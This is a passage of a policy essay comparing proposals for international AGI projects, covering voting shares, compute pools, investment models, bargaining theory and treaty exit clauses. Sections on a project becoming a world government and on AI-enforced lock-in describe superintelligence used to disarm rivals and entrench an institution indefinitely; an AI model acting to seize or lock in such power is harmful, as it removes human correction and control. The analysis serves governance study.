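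MacAskill argues that the other founders would accept such terms because the United States might otherwise build AGI alone and leave them with nothing. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries a say over only a small number of decisions and letting Washington run the project from day to day. Forethought argues that this would secure most of the benefits of a joint project while keeping the plan acceptable to Washington and free of bureaucracy. The United States would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips. The trade is reasonable for a weaker state if its say over those few decisions is real, so the counting rule matters more to it than another percentage point or two of equity.

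### Could the project become a world government?

The votes would matter far more if the project ended up running more than a laboratory. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how that could happen. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide who has final authority over it. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would also resolve unclear cases and approve changes to the AI's rules.

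If AI then improved fast enough, AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Forethought suggests that a project in this position might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competing system. The project could still hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but that would be up to its board, which would in effect be governing the world.

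In that case, the negotiators would have written a constitution while thinking they were dividing up a technology venture. The eight smaller founders would hold just under 2% each on average. A government might accept that share as a fair return on its investment and later find that it had also accepted the same share of control over everything else.

The votes would also be hard to correct. Forethought wants them fixed because a country that could create millions of digital citizens might otherwise take over by increasing its population. It wants them weighted because, with one vote per country, citizens of about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. It admits that these aims conflict, since fixed weights could become badly disproportionate. The weights in MacAskill's draft would be disproportionate from the start. The eight smaller founders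 have about 420 million people and the United States about 340 million, so an American would have more than four times the voting power of a citizen of the other founding states.

All this depends on a large "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought says that nobody can rule out an extreme case, but does not claim to know how fast, sustained or concentrated in one project the explosion would be. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a separate Forethought paper, considers progress from better software alone, after AI systems have taken over AI research. It puts the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%.

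Forethought does not specify how many years' progress a project would need to dominate the world. If it would need ten, Forethought's estimate makes the scenario fairly unlikely. If three would be enough, the scenario looks more likely than not, but only if competitors stay far enough behind. A competitor only a few months behind might begin its own intelligence explosion before the leader could prevent it, and neither would dominate the world.

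The estimates are rough. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that it did not stress enough how crude any forecast of something so unlike the past must be. MacAskill writes in his footnotes that he now gives more weight to a "relatively muted" explosion, and to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI safe. Both changes make him more hesitant about having an international project at all.

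However, a joint project would make one of the scenario's conditions more likely. The treaty would suppress competing projects, pay for much larger training runs and bring most of the chip supply chain inside one coalition. Forethought acknowledges that other countries would find it harder to restrain such a coalition than to restrain a single government. States could therefore not assume that the treaty leaves the chance of a world government unchanged. Even in milder cases, a board with a monopoly on AGI would set terms for much of the world economy, so voting shares would still carry more power than the division of profits suggests.

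### One laboratory, or one pool of chips

An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed giving a single institution a world monopoly on advanced AI development, with no founders' shares. The institution would operate from one highly secure facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would make cloud companies block every training run outside the facility that exceeded a set size, for which the paper suggests 10^24 FLOP. They would also refuse to export AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

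Any country could join the consortium and share in its benefits, but members would not automatically see its research. Hausenloy and colleagues think broad membership conflicts with security, so they would have many countries follow the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced work. Staff would sign confidentiality agreements, which they could be imprisoned for breaking, and clauses barring them from similar work elsewhere. The consortium would vet findings before sharing them, even with member states. A country that had closed its own frontier research might therefore be unable to rebuild it from what the consortium shared.

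A member also could not know when the benefits would arrive. The consortium would first try to build provably safe models no more capable than existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable models. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Early benefits would come from narrow systems for problems such as curing diseases. Because the compute threshold would fall as algorithms improved, a member could end up giving up more of its own AI work each year in return for general-purpose systems that might never come.

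*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that combines the consortium with a global compute cap, claims that the consortium "would allow the world to have democratic oversight" of the most dangerous AI. This would depend on who could outvote whom, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule. They also set aside whether the plan is politically feasible, and concede that centralising safety research could slow it. They think a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might do better, though it would be harder to secure.

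A more basic objection to the monopoly is that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an uncontrolled system built by an international laboratory would be no less dangerous than one built by anyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues can answer that their laboratory would have no competitors, so it could stop without being overtaken. This is an advantage over today's companies, but only if the member states would tolerate years without results.

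States could instead pool the hardware. One proposal would put most of the world's frontier compute into a few monitored sites under an international organisation, which would develop safe AI there and let countries use it for approved purposes. It is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in the 1950s. A minority of members, perhaps around 30%, could switch the machines off. That would make it hard for one powerful state to capture the organisation, but it would also let a fairly small bloc interrupt services that everyone else relied on.

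Governments would regain control over more of the compute as the situation stabilized, possibly under quotas that reflected population and need. There is no date for this and no formula for the quotas, so a state handing over chips could not estimate how much compute it would get back.

Belfield would also concentrate development, in a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership, alongside his agreement on chips.

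### Shares instead of a treaty

Sharing control might not require a treaty. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an arrangement in which one or more ordinary companies build AGI and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. He regards this as an improved version of what happens now. The host country, most likely the United States, would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing a product. It would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

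Bostrom thinks property law might protect foreign participants better than a treaty would. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and the other parties then have no remedy in American courts. He recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that cooperation on atomic energy should continue after the war, and that Congress cut Britain off in 1946. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes, and this protects foreign shareholders too.

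Compensation makes up for lost money, though, and a state may care more about control. Another of Bostrom's examples is the Black Hills, which the United States guaranteed to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty and seized in 1876–77 after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this had been an illegal taking and awarded about $100 million, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. A government that lost its influence over superintelligence might also refuse compensation.

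A state that misjudges the future can sell its shares, whereas a party that regrets a chip quota has nothing to sell. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, an investing country would also not have to close its own laboratories, so it would have less to recover if it changed its mind. But it would get fewer guarantees. The host might restrict exports of the best AI on security grounds, and the investors' countries could then be unable to buy the product that paid their dividends. Investors would normally pay tax to the host as well, and Bostrom suggests that some countries might prefer an organisation like Intelsat for that reason.

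He leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there were only one, the host country might shut down the company's domestic competitors and press other countries to ban theirs. Those countries would give up about as much as under MacAskill's treaty, but they wouldn't get a founder's vote.

The voting rules could also mislead investors. Bostrom sketches three classes of share, with one, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy one-vote shares, citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and the founders might receive 1,000-vote shares. If 99.9% of the shares carried one vote and 0.1% carried 1,000, the holders of the 0.1% would have a majority. Bostrom's numbers are illustrative, and he wants both profits and votes spread widely. But a state could own a fifth of such a company and have almost no influence.

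This weakens his comparison on fairness. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). He puts a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else at about 0.96, and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. On those figures, open investment is somewhat more equal. But the second figure measures only share ownership, and special voting classes would make control more concentrated than ownership.

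### Legitimacy, outsiders and concentrated power

MacAskill's founding states contain about 9% of the world's people, and he calls the group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any international control over AGI, since the United States would not accept less influence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people makes the number of people represented 100 million times larger, while then including all of humanity makes it less than 100 times larger again. That is a good argument for preferring a coalition to a dictator, but the size of the first step does not reduce the interests of the remaining billions or justify leaving them out.

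Forethought also doubts that a global democracy would be safer. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Even if those answers predict how governments would vote on AI, they are a stronger reason to exclude particular governments than to deny a founder's seat to Brazil or India, for example.

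China would have a veto under the MIRI draft, but under MacAskill's it could be outvoted even if it bought every share on sale. With all the equity counted, the United States and the other founders would still have the 67% needed to amend the treaty over China's objection. MacAskill expects the United States to refuse to make China a founder, and he accepts that a project without China could lead to a race or a conflict.

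His remedy is to give outsiders reasons to tolerate the project, including profits, access to AI and a promise that members will not use it to violate their sovereignty. The first two might work, but if the project did become a world government, which is when outsiders would most need the promise, nobody would be strong enough to enforce it. Bostrom relies on investment for a similar purpose but claims less for it. He thinks shares in an American company might make rivals a little less eager to race but would not currently persuade any of them to stop.

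One reader, who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that Bostrom's own plan was unfair because it would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and investors who had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under the existing rules, but that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily.

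Another reader feared that the people running a company might shape a superintelligence to serve themselves. Bostrom answered that officials abuse their positions too, and that under his model a dangerous step would need approval from both the company and the host government, whereas a state-run project would need only the government's. The second veto is useful while the company and government remain independent, but Bostrom expects them to work unusually closely if AI advances quickly, perhaps with officials placed inside the company. Both veto holders would also be in the same country, so other governments would have to rely on their shares in the company, control of their own markets and ordinary diplomacy.

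## What theories of bargaining and contracts predict

Economists and political scientists have modeled how states bargain when they do not know what a deal will be worth. The models predict when a misjudged concession will be large, which clauses would make it smaller, and what drawbacks those clauses would have. These predictions rest only on the models' assumptions, some of which fit tariffs better than they fit AI.

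### The price of a wrong forecast

Suppose state A holds a right, such as permission to train AI above a certain size, and state B offers to buy it. The right will turn out to be worth 5 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1, whichever state holds it. On average it is worth

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 200 = 24.5.

A's negotiators know both possible values but think the high one has a probability of only 0.01. They therefore value the right at 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 200 = 6.95 and accept 10 for it, expecting a profit of about 3. In fact the high value occurs one time in ten, so A loses 190 in those cases and 14.5 on average.

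A clause could let A buy the right back for 30. A would use it only if the right's value turned out to be high, and would then lose 30 instead of 200. But B would have to return the right just when it was worth most, so B would pay much less for it.

| | No clause | Buy-back at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A's true expected cost | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| A's own estimate of that cost | 6.95 | 5.25 |
| The most B would pay | 24.5 | 7.5 |

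The old price of 10 is no longer available. If they settle on 7, A loses 0.5 on average instead of 14.5, and at worst it loses 23.

With the clause, A's estimate of the probability is still off by 0.09, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 195 to 25. A therefore misvalues the right by 2.25 instead of 17.55. The basic case for flexible terms in an AI agreement is that they reduce the effect of forecasting errors, since nobody can promise better forecasts.

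A probably won't ask for the clause, though, because it would have to accept 7 instead of 10 in exchange for protection that it thinks is worth 1.70. The governments that most underestimate AI will be the least willing to accept less in exchange for such a clause.

A could still learn something by asking. B needs a discount of 17 to be no worse off with the clause, ten times what A thinks the clause is worth. If B turns down a modest discount, that is some evidence that B thinks the high value is more likely than A does.

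The example is artificial in two important ways. First, both states value the right equally, so A sells only because it misjudges the odds. A real agreement could benefit both sides even if they judged the odds correctly. Second, A gets back something worth 200 when it pays the 30. If its engineers had left by then, the clause would restore A's permission to train large systems but not its ability to do so.

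### Gaps in the text

A could also list the possible outcomes, which real negotiators cannot do. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not say what happens in some situation that later arises. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that unforeseen situations are awkward for states partly because they make it unclear what counts as breaking the agreement. He refers to the economists Oliver Hart and Oliver Williamson, whose work explains how one side can exploit gaps in a contract.

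Their central problem is called hold-up. Suppose A promises to supply B with the current generation of AI chips at a fixed price, and B spends 100 on a data centre that works only with A's chips. The data centre will provide services worth 150, so B expects to gain 50. Then a new generation of chips, which the agreement does not cover, replaces the old one. B can't recover the 100 it spent, and its data centre is useless without the new chips, so A can demand half of the 150. B pays 75, keeps 75 and ends up 25 worse off than if it had built nothing. If B expects this, it won't build, and both states lose their share of a worthwhile project.

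Hart's solution is generally to give the residual control rights, meaning the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open, to whoever makes the most important investments, because the party that has these rights can't be held up in this way. The United States and China would hold most of them under the MIRI draft, while under MacAskill's plan the United States would hold most of them through its majority of the votes. On Hart's reasoning, a state such as South Korea should care at least as much about who decides the open questions as about the size of its quota, and should hesitate to build its economy around models or chips that others could withdraw.

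Flexible terms can cause hold-up too. If B had spent heavily to make the purchased right worth 300 to itself, A could demand a payment for not buying it back at 30. B would want a long notice period or compensation for its investment, and would invest less if it got neither.

### Trial periods

Negotiators who can't write a rule for every situation could sign for a short period and see what happens. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this choice for parties who are uncertain how the gains will be divided and learn this through experience.

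A 2011 summary of the paper, on the blog Monotonous Menagerie, describes the simplest version. Two risk-averse states first agree on how they expect to divide the gains. They then choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements, with a renegotiation in between to realign the shares. Renegotiating and breaking a promise are both costly, and writing an agreement to cover every contingency would be so costly that the states never try.

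Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each expect to gain 50 a year from an agreement, but one will actually gain 80 and the other 20, and neither knows which. Under a twenty-year agreement, the state that gains 20 a year receives 400 instead of the 1,000 it expected. If the two renegotiate after five years and restore the equal division, it receives 5 × 20 + 15 × 50 = 850, less its negotiating costs. A risk-averse state would give up a fair amount to narrow the range of outcomes in this way.

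The model predicts that states will prefer shorter agreements when they are more uncertain about how the gains will be divided. It also predicts that a trial period is less useful when there is more noise, meaning other influences on the results. An agreement to cap compute would probably involve a lot of both uncertainty and noise. If a country's software industry shrank after it joined, the cause could be the cap, foreign competition or a change in the technology, and five years of data might not be enough to tell which. A short term helps only if the parties can learn from it, so an agreement with an early expiry date also needs measurements that separate its effects from other influences. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tests the general prediction on a sample of past treaties.

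A bigger difficulty for AI is that renegotiation in her model reflects what the parties have learned but not changes in their bargaining power. The state that got 80 a year for five years could have spent it on chips and researchers, and would then have less reason to return to an equal division. *Shadow of the Polls* (2016), by Peter Buisseret and Dan Bernhardt, is closer. In their model of governments that face elections, the first agreement becomes the starting point for any later renegotiation, and governments can't commit in advance to how they will negotiate. An expiry date would protect a weaker state better if the treaty also specified what would apply when the parties failed to agree on a successor.

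### Why a lasting deal is harder to strike

Duration also affects whether states reach an agreement. Earlier scholars of cooperation argued that states cooperate more easily when they care a lot about the future, because they have more to lose from retaliation. Fearon agrees that caring about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but he shows that it can also make the deal harder to reach.

His model has two phases. In the first, two states choose between deals x and y. State 1 gets a share x or y of the yearly benefit, where x is the larger, and state 2 gets the rest. Each state waits for the other to give way and pays a yearly cost, c₁ or c₂, until one does. In the second phase they carry out the deal. Either can gain an amount a per year by cheating, until the other notices after a delay Δ. Cooperation then ends for good. A state that receives a share z will keep its word if

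rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)],

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, c is its own cost of having no deal, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose r is 10% a year, c is 1 and cheating brings in 10 a year, ten times the total benefit of the deal. An equal division then holds as long as each side would detect cheating within about eighteen months. If one state gets only a tenth of the benefit, it is more tempted to cheat, and the other side would have to detect cheating within about a year. If cheating brings in 100 a year, perhaps because the cheater can train a far stronger system, even an equal division holds only if cheating would be detected within about eight weeks. A compute cap could therefore fail as AI became more valuable, even if inspectors could detect cheating as quickly as before.

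The first phase works the other way. If neither state gives way at once, the average time until they agree is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon considers a case in which x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 10%. The average wait is then one year, but it would be five years if r were 2%. States with a lower r are more patient, and they hold out because better terms would pay off for longer and because giving way tomorrow is little worse for them than giving way today. States settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited time. A fixed-term AI agreement should therefore be easier to conclude than a permanent one, unless the parties expect the first set of terms to shape all the later ones.

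Hard bargaining may not protect states from careless permanent concessions, because negotiators who underestimate the stakes give way sooner. If they believed that the two deals differed by 0.1 when the real difference was 1, the average wait in Fearon's case would be about a month instead of a year.

The result about delay depends on strong assumptions, including Fearon's assumption that only two deals are possible. Standard models predict immediate agreement if states know each other's costs and can divide the gains however they like, but give conflicting predictions if states have private information. Fearon's historical evidence is suggestive but not systematic. In June 1955, for example, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. Fearon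 takes this as a sign that Washington was holding out for better terms, even though the arms race was costly.

He also points out that retaliation sustains a deal only while the injured state can still retaliate, which may matter more for AI. If the deal itself makes one side stronger, that side can later break its promises and the other can no longer punish it. Tariff agreements rarely shift power this much, but an agreement that closed one country's frontier laboratories and left another's open could do so within a few years. States can avoid the problem if they manage to divide the gains so that their relative power stays the same. For compute, that might mean adjusting the shares as each side's capabilities change, which requires an agreed way to measure them.

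### Paying to suspend a promise

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, partly answer Fearon. Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend a concession without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner argue that these clauses make a deal easier to reach, because a state that can suspend a concession later has less need to bargain hard over the original terms.

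In their model, two governments trade with each other and face unpredictable pressure from their own industries for protection. In each period a government can keep its tariffs low, raise them and pay a penalty k, or raise them without paying, in which case the other government retaliates permanently. K is the penalty at which a government would be equally happy to pay and return to the agreement or to walk away from it.

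Suppose K is 50. If the penalty is 20, a government that would gain 10 from raising its tariffs keeps them low, and one that would gain 35 or 80 pays the penalty and returns to the agreement afterwards. If the penalty is 70, a government that would gain 60 abandons the agreement rather than pay. If the penalty is only 1, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. The best penalty is therefore moderate. No outside power needs to collect it, because a government pays willingly to preserve the benefits of future cooperation. The international body only has to check that the government paid and tell the others.

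This mechanism works less well for compute than for tariffs. If a country lowers a tariff again after two years, trade returns to roughly where it was. But a country that suspended a compute cap for two years and trained a much stronger model would still have the model when the cap resumed. The penalty would have to reflect the model's lasting value, or the country would have to stop using the model. Escape clauses look more promising for obligations that a state can fully resume, such as a promise to keep buying from a particular supplier or to let inspectors visit every month. Rosendorff and Milner also assume two identical countries, so they don't account for the possibility that a large country could bear a penalty that would ruin a small one.

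### Leaving freely

Letting any party leave whenever it liked would be stronger protection. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) examines what happens when two states have this right but do not know which of them the agreement will favour.

Without an agreement, each state gets a steady income of s a year. With one, the favoured state receives a reward h at random times, on average λ times a year, and the other receives nothing. The states can learn which of them is favoured only from experience. If s is 1 and λh is 3, the agreement produces a total of 3 a year, compared with 2 without it, so it is worth having.

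If the reward rate is the same whichever state is favoured, a state will take part only if it thinks its chance of being favoured is at least one third. If both believe the odds are 80 to 20, the state with the 20% chance expects 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and stays out, even though the total gain would be just as large. If they do sign, the first reward reveals which state is favoured, and the other leaves at once. Bowen and colleagues state more generally that some efficient agreements never start, and those that do are certain to end.

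They compare this with the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which made final rulings in trade disputes. The United States learned over time that the rulings tended to go against the special tariffs it used to protect its industries, and it disabled the body in 2019.

Free exit therefore protects a state from a bad division, but it also prevents or ends some useful agreements. The model has no side payments, which might persuade the losing state to stay. In the model, a state that leaves can also go back to its old income. This assumption is the most likely to fail for AI, because the income a country could go back to would shrink each year after it closed its laboratories.

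Bowen and colleagues also find that slow rulings and vague terms can sometimes raise total welfare, which includes benefits to the wider society, such as lower prices from a trade agreement, as well as the two parties' gains. When the reward rate is the same for both parties, they do better with fast rulings because they would rather have an uncertain reward sooner. Slow rulings are better for society because the agreement lasts longer while neither party knows that it is losing. Uncertainty can also help an agreement form. The undefined term "incidents" in the American and Chinese announcements may do this by letting both governments take part before either knows how much it has promised to reveal.

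### Waiting to learn more

A state that can't get good terms for changing or leaving an agreement could delay signing it. In the 1970s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the example of developing wild land to show that when a choice is irreversible and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own.

Suppose B offers 30 for the right in the earlier example because it gains extra security from A's restraint. The true average value is 24.5, so A would gain 5.5 on average by selling now. If A waited a year, learned the true value and sold only if it was 5, it would gain 25 nine times out of ten, or 22.5 on average. Waiting is therefore worth 17 more if the offer still stands. A should wait unless there is more than about a 76% chance that B will withdraw the offer. But if A's negotiators still think the high value has a probability of 0.01, they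 will wait only if they put that chance below about 7%. They underestimate the value of waiting because they underestimate how valuable AI might become.

A clause that let A buy the right back at the sale price of 30 would also give it 22.5 on average, with no risk of losing the offer. In this sense, a reversible agreement lets a party wait without missing the opportunity. This works only if the agreement can be reversed in practice.

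The argument can also favour acting early, because failing to agree can be irreversible too. MIRI's researchers would say that a halt keeps the option of building superintelligence later, whereas building it too soon could end all the options. If they are right about the danger, the value of flexibility is a reason to halt early, but also a reason to keep the halt easy to lift. Someone who thinks the danger is small will see the loss of a research community as the less reversible outcome. Choosing between these views requires estimates of how likely and how lasting each loss would be, which the mathematics doesn't provide.

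### The case for agreeing early

Another argument for early agreement does not rely on catastrophe. *The Calculus of Consent*, by James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962), argues that people choose fairer rules when they don't know what position they will later occupy. Suppose two states must divide 100 units of compute before they know which will lead in AI. One rule gives the leader 90 and the other state 10, while a second gives them 60 and 40. If each state has an even chance of leading, it expects 50 on average under both rules, so any state that dislikes risk prefers the second. Once a state knows it will lead, it prefers the first and can block the second. The model of Bowen and colleagues gives this argument some support, since its agreements form only when neither side is too sure of winning.

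*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models an AI race between two states and reaches a more qualified result. Both states accumulate knowledge through research. Discoveries arrive at random times and bring immediate benefits, but some cause accidents that harm both states. The first state to reach "transformative" AI gains very large advantages and imposes a loss on the other. The leader may share some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology.

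Whether such a bargain is possible depends on the gap between the leader and the laggard. If small advances bring little benefit, a leader can persuade a rival that is far behind to stay out of the race. If small advances are valuable and the final prize is large, a deal is possible only when the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make one. When the rewards of winning are high, the gap sometimes has to be neither too small nor too large, presumably because a very close rival has too good a chance of winning to give up. A laggard that expects to fall further behind therefore has a reason to negotiate soon, while two equally matched states might find that it is too early for a deal.

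In the model, payments may not secure the laggard's restraint. If the leader promised money every year, it would have no reason to continue paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer race effectively. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the laggard could take the money and carry on racing. Shared knowledge, by contrast, keeps the laggard able to race again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal. Stafford and Trager find that sharing knowledge can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

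This is an argument against making states destroy their own capacity. MacAskill's non-members would give up frontier training in return for profits and cheap access to AI. If they lost the ability to start again, the project would have less and less reason to be generous. The MIRI draft does not rely on a leader sharing its discoveries, but it would also weaken states' threat to leave, because a departing state must give up its chip clusters.

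The case for early agreement has weaknesses. The uncertainty that is supposed to make states fair is already limited, because everyone knows that the United States leads in AI and that TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Two governments that did not know who would lead could also agree on a fair division and still badly underestimate what they were dividing or promising not to build.

The most serious problem with an early agreement is that the losing state will want to leave or renegotiate once the winner is known. The agreement will probably not last if that state can leave easily, and if it does last, it will be because the loser is locked in. States could reduce this conflict by agreeing early to a procedure for setting and revising the shares, and deciding the quantities when they know more. The argument for early agreement is most convincing for such a procedure, because its effects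 on each state are still uncertain when they commit to it.

### Agreements that AI could enforce

All these models assume that a state can break an agreement and accept the consequences, as Hungary did when it stopped work on the Danube dams. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make breaking an agreement impossible.

Institutions change today partly because the people who run them die, change their minds or reinterpret the rules. Digital information need not decay, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors by comparing them. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that an AGI system could store a detailed record of an institution's goals this way. If the system's behaviour began to drift, other systems could compare it with an earlier version and restore it. The system could also understand what the founders meant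 and apply it to situations they never considered, so the institution would not depend on a fixed text that becomes less relevant over time.

AI systems could then do the work of inspectors, police and soldiers. A ruler or treaty body would no longer need the cooperation of many people, who might refuse or rebel. Copies of the systems in many places could survive natural disasters. The paper concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

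The conclusion holds only if someone can build AGI and make it reliably pursue the goals it is given. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to make it do that. The institution must also have no rival strong enough to overthrow it, and its founders must want it to last. The paper claims that this kind of lock-in would be technically feasible, not that it is likely. Two hostile powers with their own AI systems could enforce an agreement for some time even if neither could make it permanent.

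Even a much weaker form of AI enforcement would change the earlier predictions. In Fearon's model, better monitoring shortens the time a state takes to notice cheating, so states could enforce more agreements, including very unequal ones. They would also have reason to bargain harder over the terms. Governments now escape some bad agreements by ignoring them or stretching their meaning, and AI enforcement could prevent both.

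The same enforcer could reliably carry out a buy-back clause, an expiry date or a duty to renegotiate, even against a powerful state that wanted to ignore it, but only if the parties had included those terms before they handed over control. Under an ordinary treaty, states that forget to provide for change can still find a political way around the text. Finnveden and his co-authors think AI could remove that option.

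## What data on past treaties show about foresight and flexibility

States almost always provide for change when they write a treaty. Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register, and had coders record hundreds of features of each. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. They date from 1925 to 2004, with more than two thirds from the last three decades of the twentieth century. All but 13 have an end date, a withdrawal clause or an escape clause.

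### How many treaties allow for change

The shares below come from Koremenos's chapter *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016). Except for the 13, the counts are simple multiplication.

| Feature | Share of the sample | Agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | 70% | about 164 |
| Escape clause | 19% | about 44 |
| No end date, withdrawal clause or escape clause | about 6% | 13 |

The typical agreement also has an end date, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), the book that includes that chapter. More than 80% of the economic agreements expire on a set date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

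By subtraction, about 57 agreements, a quarter of the sample, have no withdrawal clause but have an end date, an escape clause or both. A party that regretted joining one of these generally had to wait for it to expire or, at best, could suspend part of it.

By these measures, the AI drafts are not unusually rigid. The MIRI draft has a withdrawal clause, and MacAskill's plan has none but is meant to be interim. However, the high share of treaties with exit clauses does not show that leaving them was easy. The MIRI draft would count toward the 70%, even though a state that left would have to give up its chip clusters.

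### Do states use short terms when the future is unclear?

Koremenos predicted that uncertainty leads states to choose shorter agreements. To test this, she had one group of coders judge how uncertain each agreement's circumstances were and another record its clauses. An agreement counted as highly uncertain if outside shocks could substantially change who gained from it, or if nobody could be confident how it would work in practice. Koremenos (2019) reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that 60% of the sample met this standard, including agreements on coffee and sugar quotas.

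Koremenos found good support for the prediction. End dates were more common where uncertainty was high and states were more averse to risk, and less common where a finite agreement was more burdensome to use. A division of compute would almost certainly count as highly uncertain, so the MIRI draft, which has no end date, departs from what states have usually done in such cases.

American practice suggests one reason an AI agreement might also depart from this pattern. The United States took part in 76 of the agreements in the sample, some as formal treaties and others as executive agreements, which a president can conclude without the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The executive agreements were far more likely to deal with uncertain matters and to have an end date. Koremenos suggests that governments may prefer them in such cases because they are easier to amend or replace. If a compute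 treaty had to go back to the Senate every five years, its drafters would have a strong reason to make it permanent.

The correlation is limited evidence of foresight because the coders worked long after most of the agreements were signed, and may have judged a market volatile partly because they knew about its later shocks. Nobody compared the negotiators' forecasts with what happened. The sample therefore supports the claim that states often recognise which subjects are unpredictable, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they misjudge what they are conceding.

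The data also can't show how much good an end date would do. States choose their own clauses, and those that choose a short term may differ in other ways, such as having less at stake or trusting each other less. The data also leave out agreements that states discussed but never signed. If uncertainty about future gains ended some of those negotiations, looking only at signed agreements makes flexible clauses seem more effective than they are.

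### What an end date did for coffee

One agreement in this literature, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, divided the export market by quota. It gave each exporting country a share in order to raise and steady the price, and relied on importing countries to police the shares. The shares also determined each exporter's number of votes. Brazil and Colombia, which dominated the trade at the time, wanted to fix the shares, while many African producers, whose capacity was growing fast, wanted them to remain adjustable.

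Giving the coffee agreement an end date settled the dispute over quotas. Koremenos argues that the dispute would otherwise have been intractable, and that the United States would probably not have joined. The US government disliked cartels but feared that falling coffee prices would destabilise its Latin American neighbours during the Cold War. The exporters changed the division of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the first agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 agreement, a drop of about a fifth.

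This is encouraging for anyone who wants to divide compute for a few years at a time, but the coffee quotas limited only exports. African producers could keep planting trees while the quotas were in force and come to the next round with more coffee and a stronger claim. A cap on training runs would restrict the growth of capacity itself, so a state with a small quota might come to the next round weaker. The coffee shares also had two decades to move eight percentage points, while the shares in an AI agreement might be badly out of date after two years.

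Expiry can also make a useful agreement look like a failure. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared how long American treaties and executive agreements stayed on the official US list of treaties in force, and concluded that treaties were more durable. Koremenos objected that many of the agreements that dropped off the list had expired as planned, often to make way for a successor. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on sales of American farm products, changing the goods and quantities each time. Similarly, a treaty's age alone doesn't show whether its members value it or are locked in.

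End dates also seem to make agreements quicker to conclude. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements from several fields and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last longer. But permanent agreements may also tend to deal with harder subjects, which would itself lengthen the talks. The sample also could not include negotiations that never produced an agreement.

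### Notice periods and waiting periods

A withdrawal clause can slow a departure with a waiting period, which prevents any party from leaving during the agreement's first years, and a notice period, which sets how long a party remains bound after announcing that it will leave. These clauses vary widely. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, but the Paris Agreement on climate change has a three-year waiting period followed by at least twelve months' notice (Huikuri 2023).

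These periods can add up to several years. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, which had entered into force on 4 November 2016. The earliest it could formally leave was therefore 4 November 2020, more than three years after the announcement and one day after the next presidential election. Joe Biden won that election and returned the country to the agreement within months.

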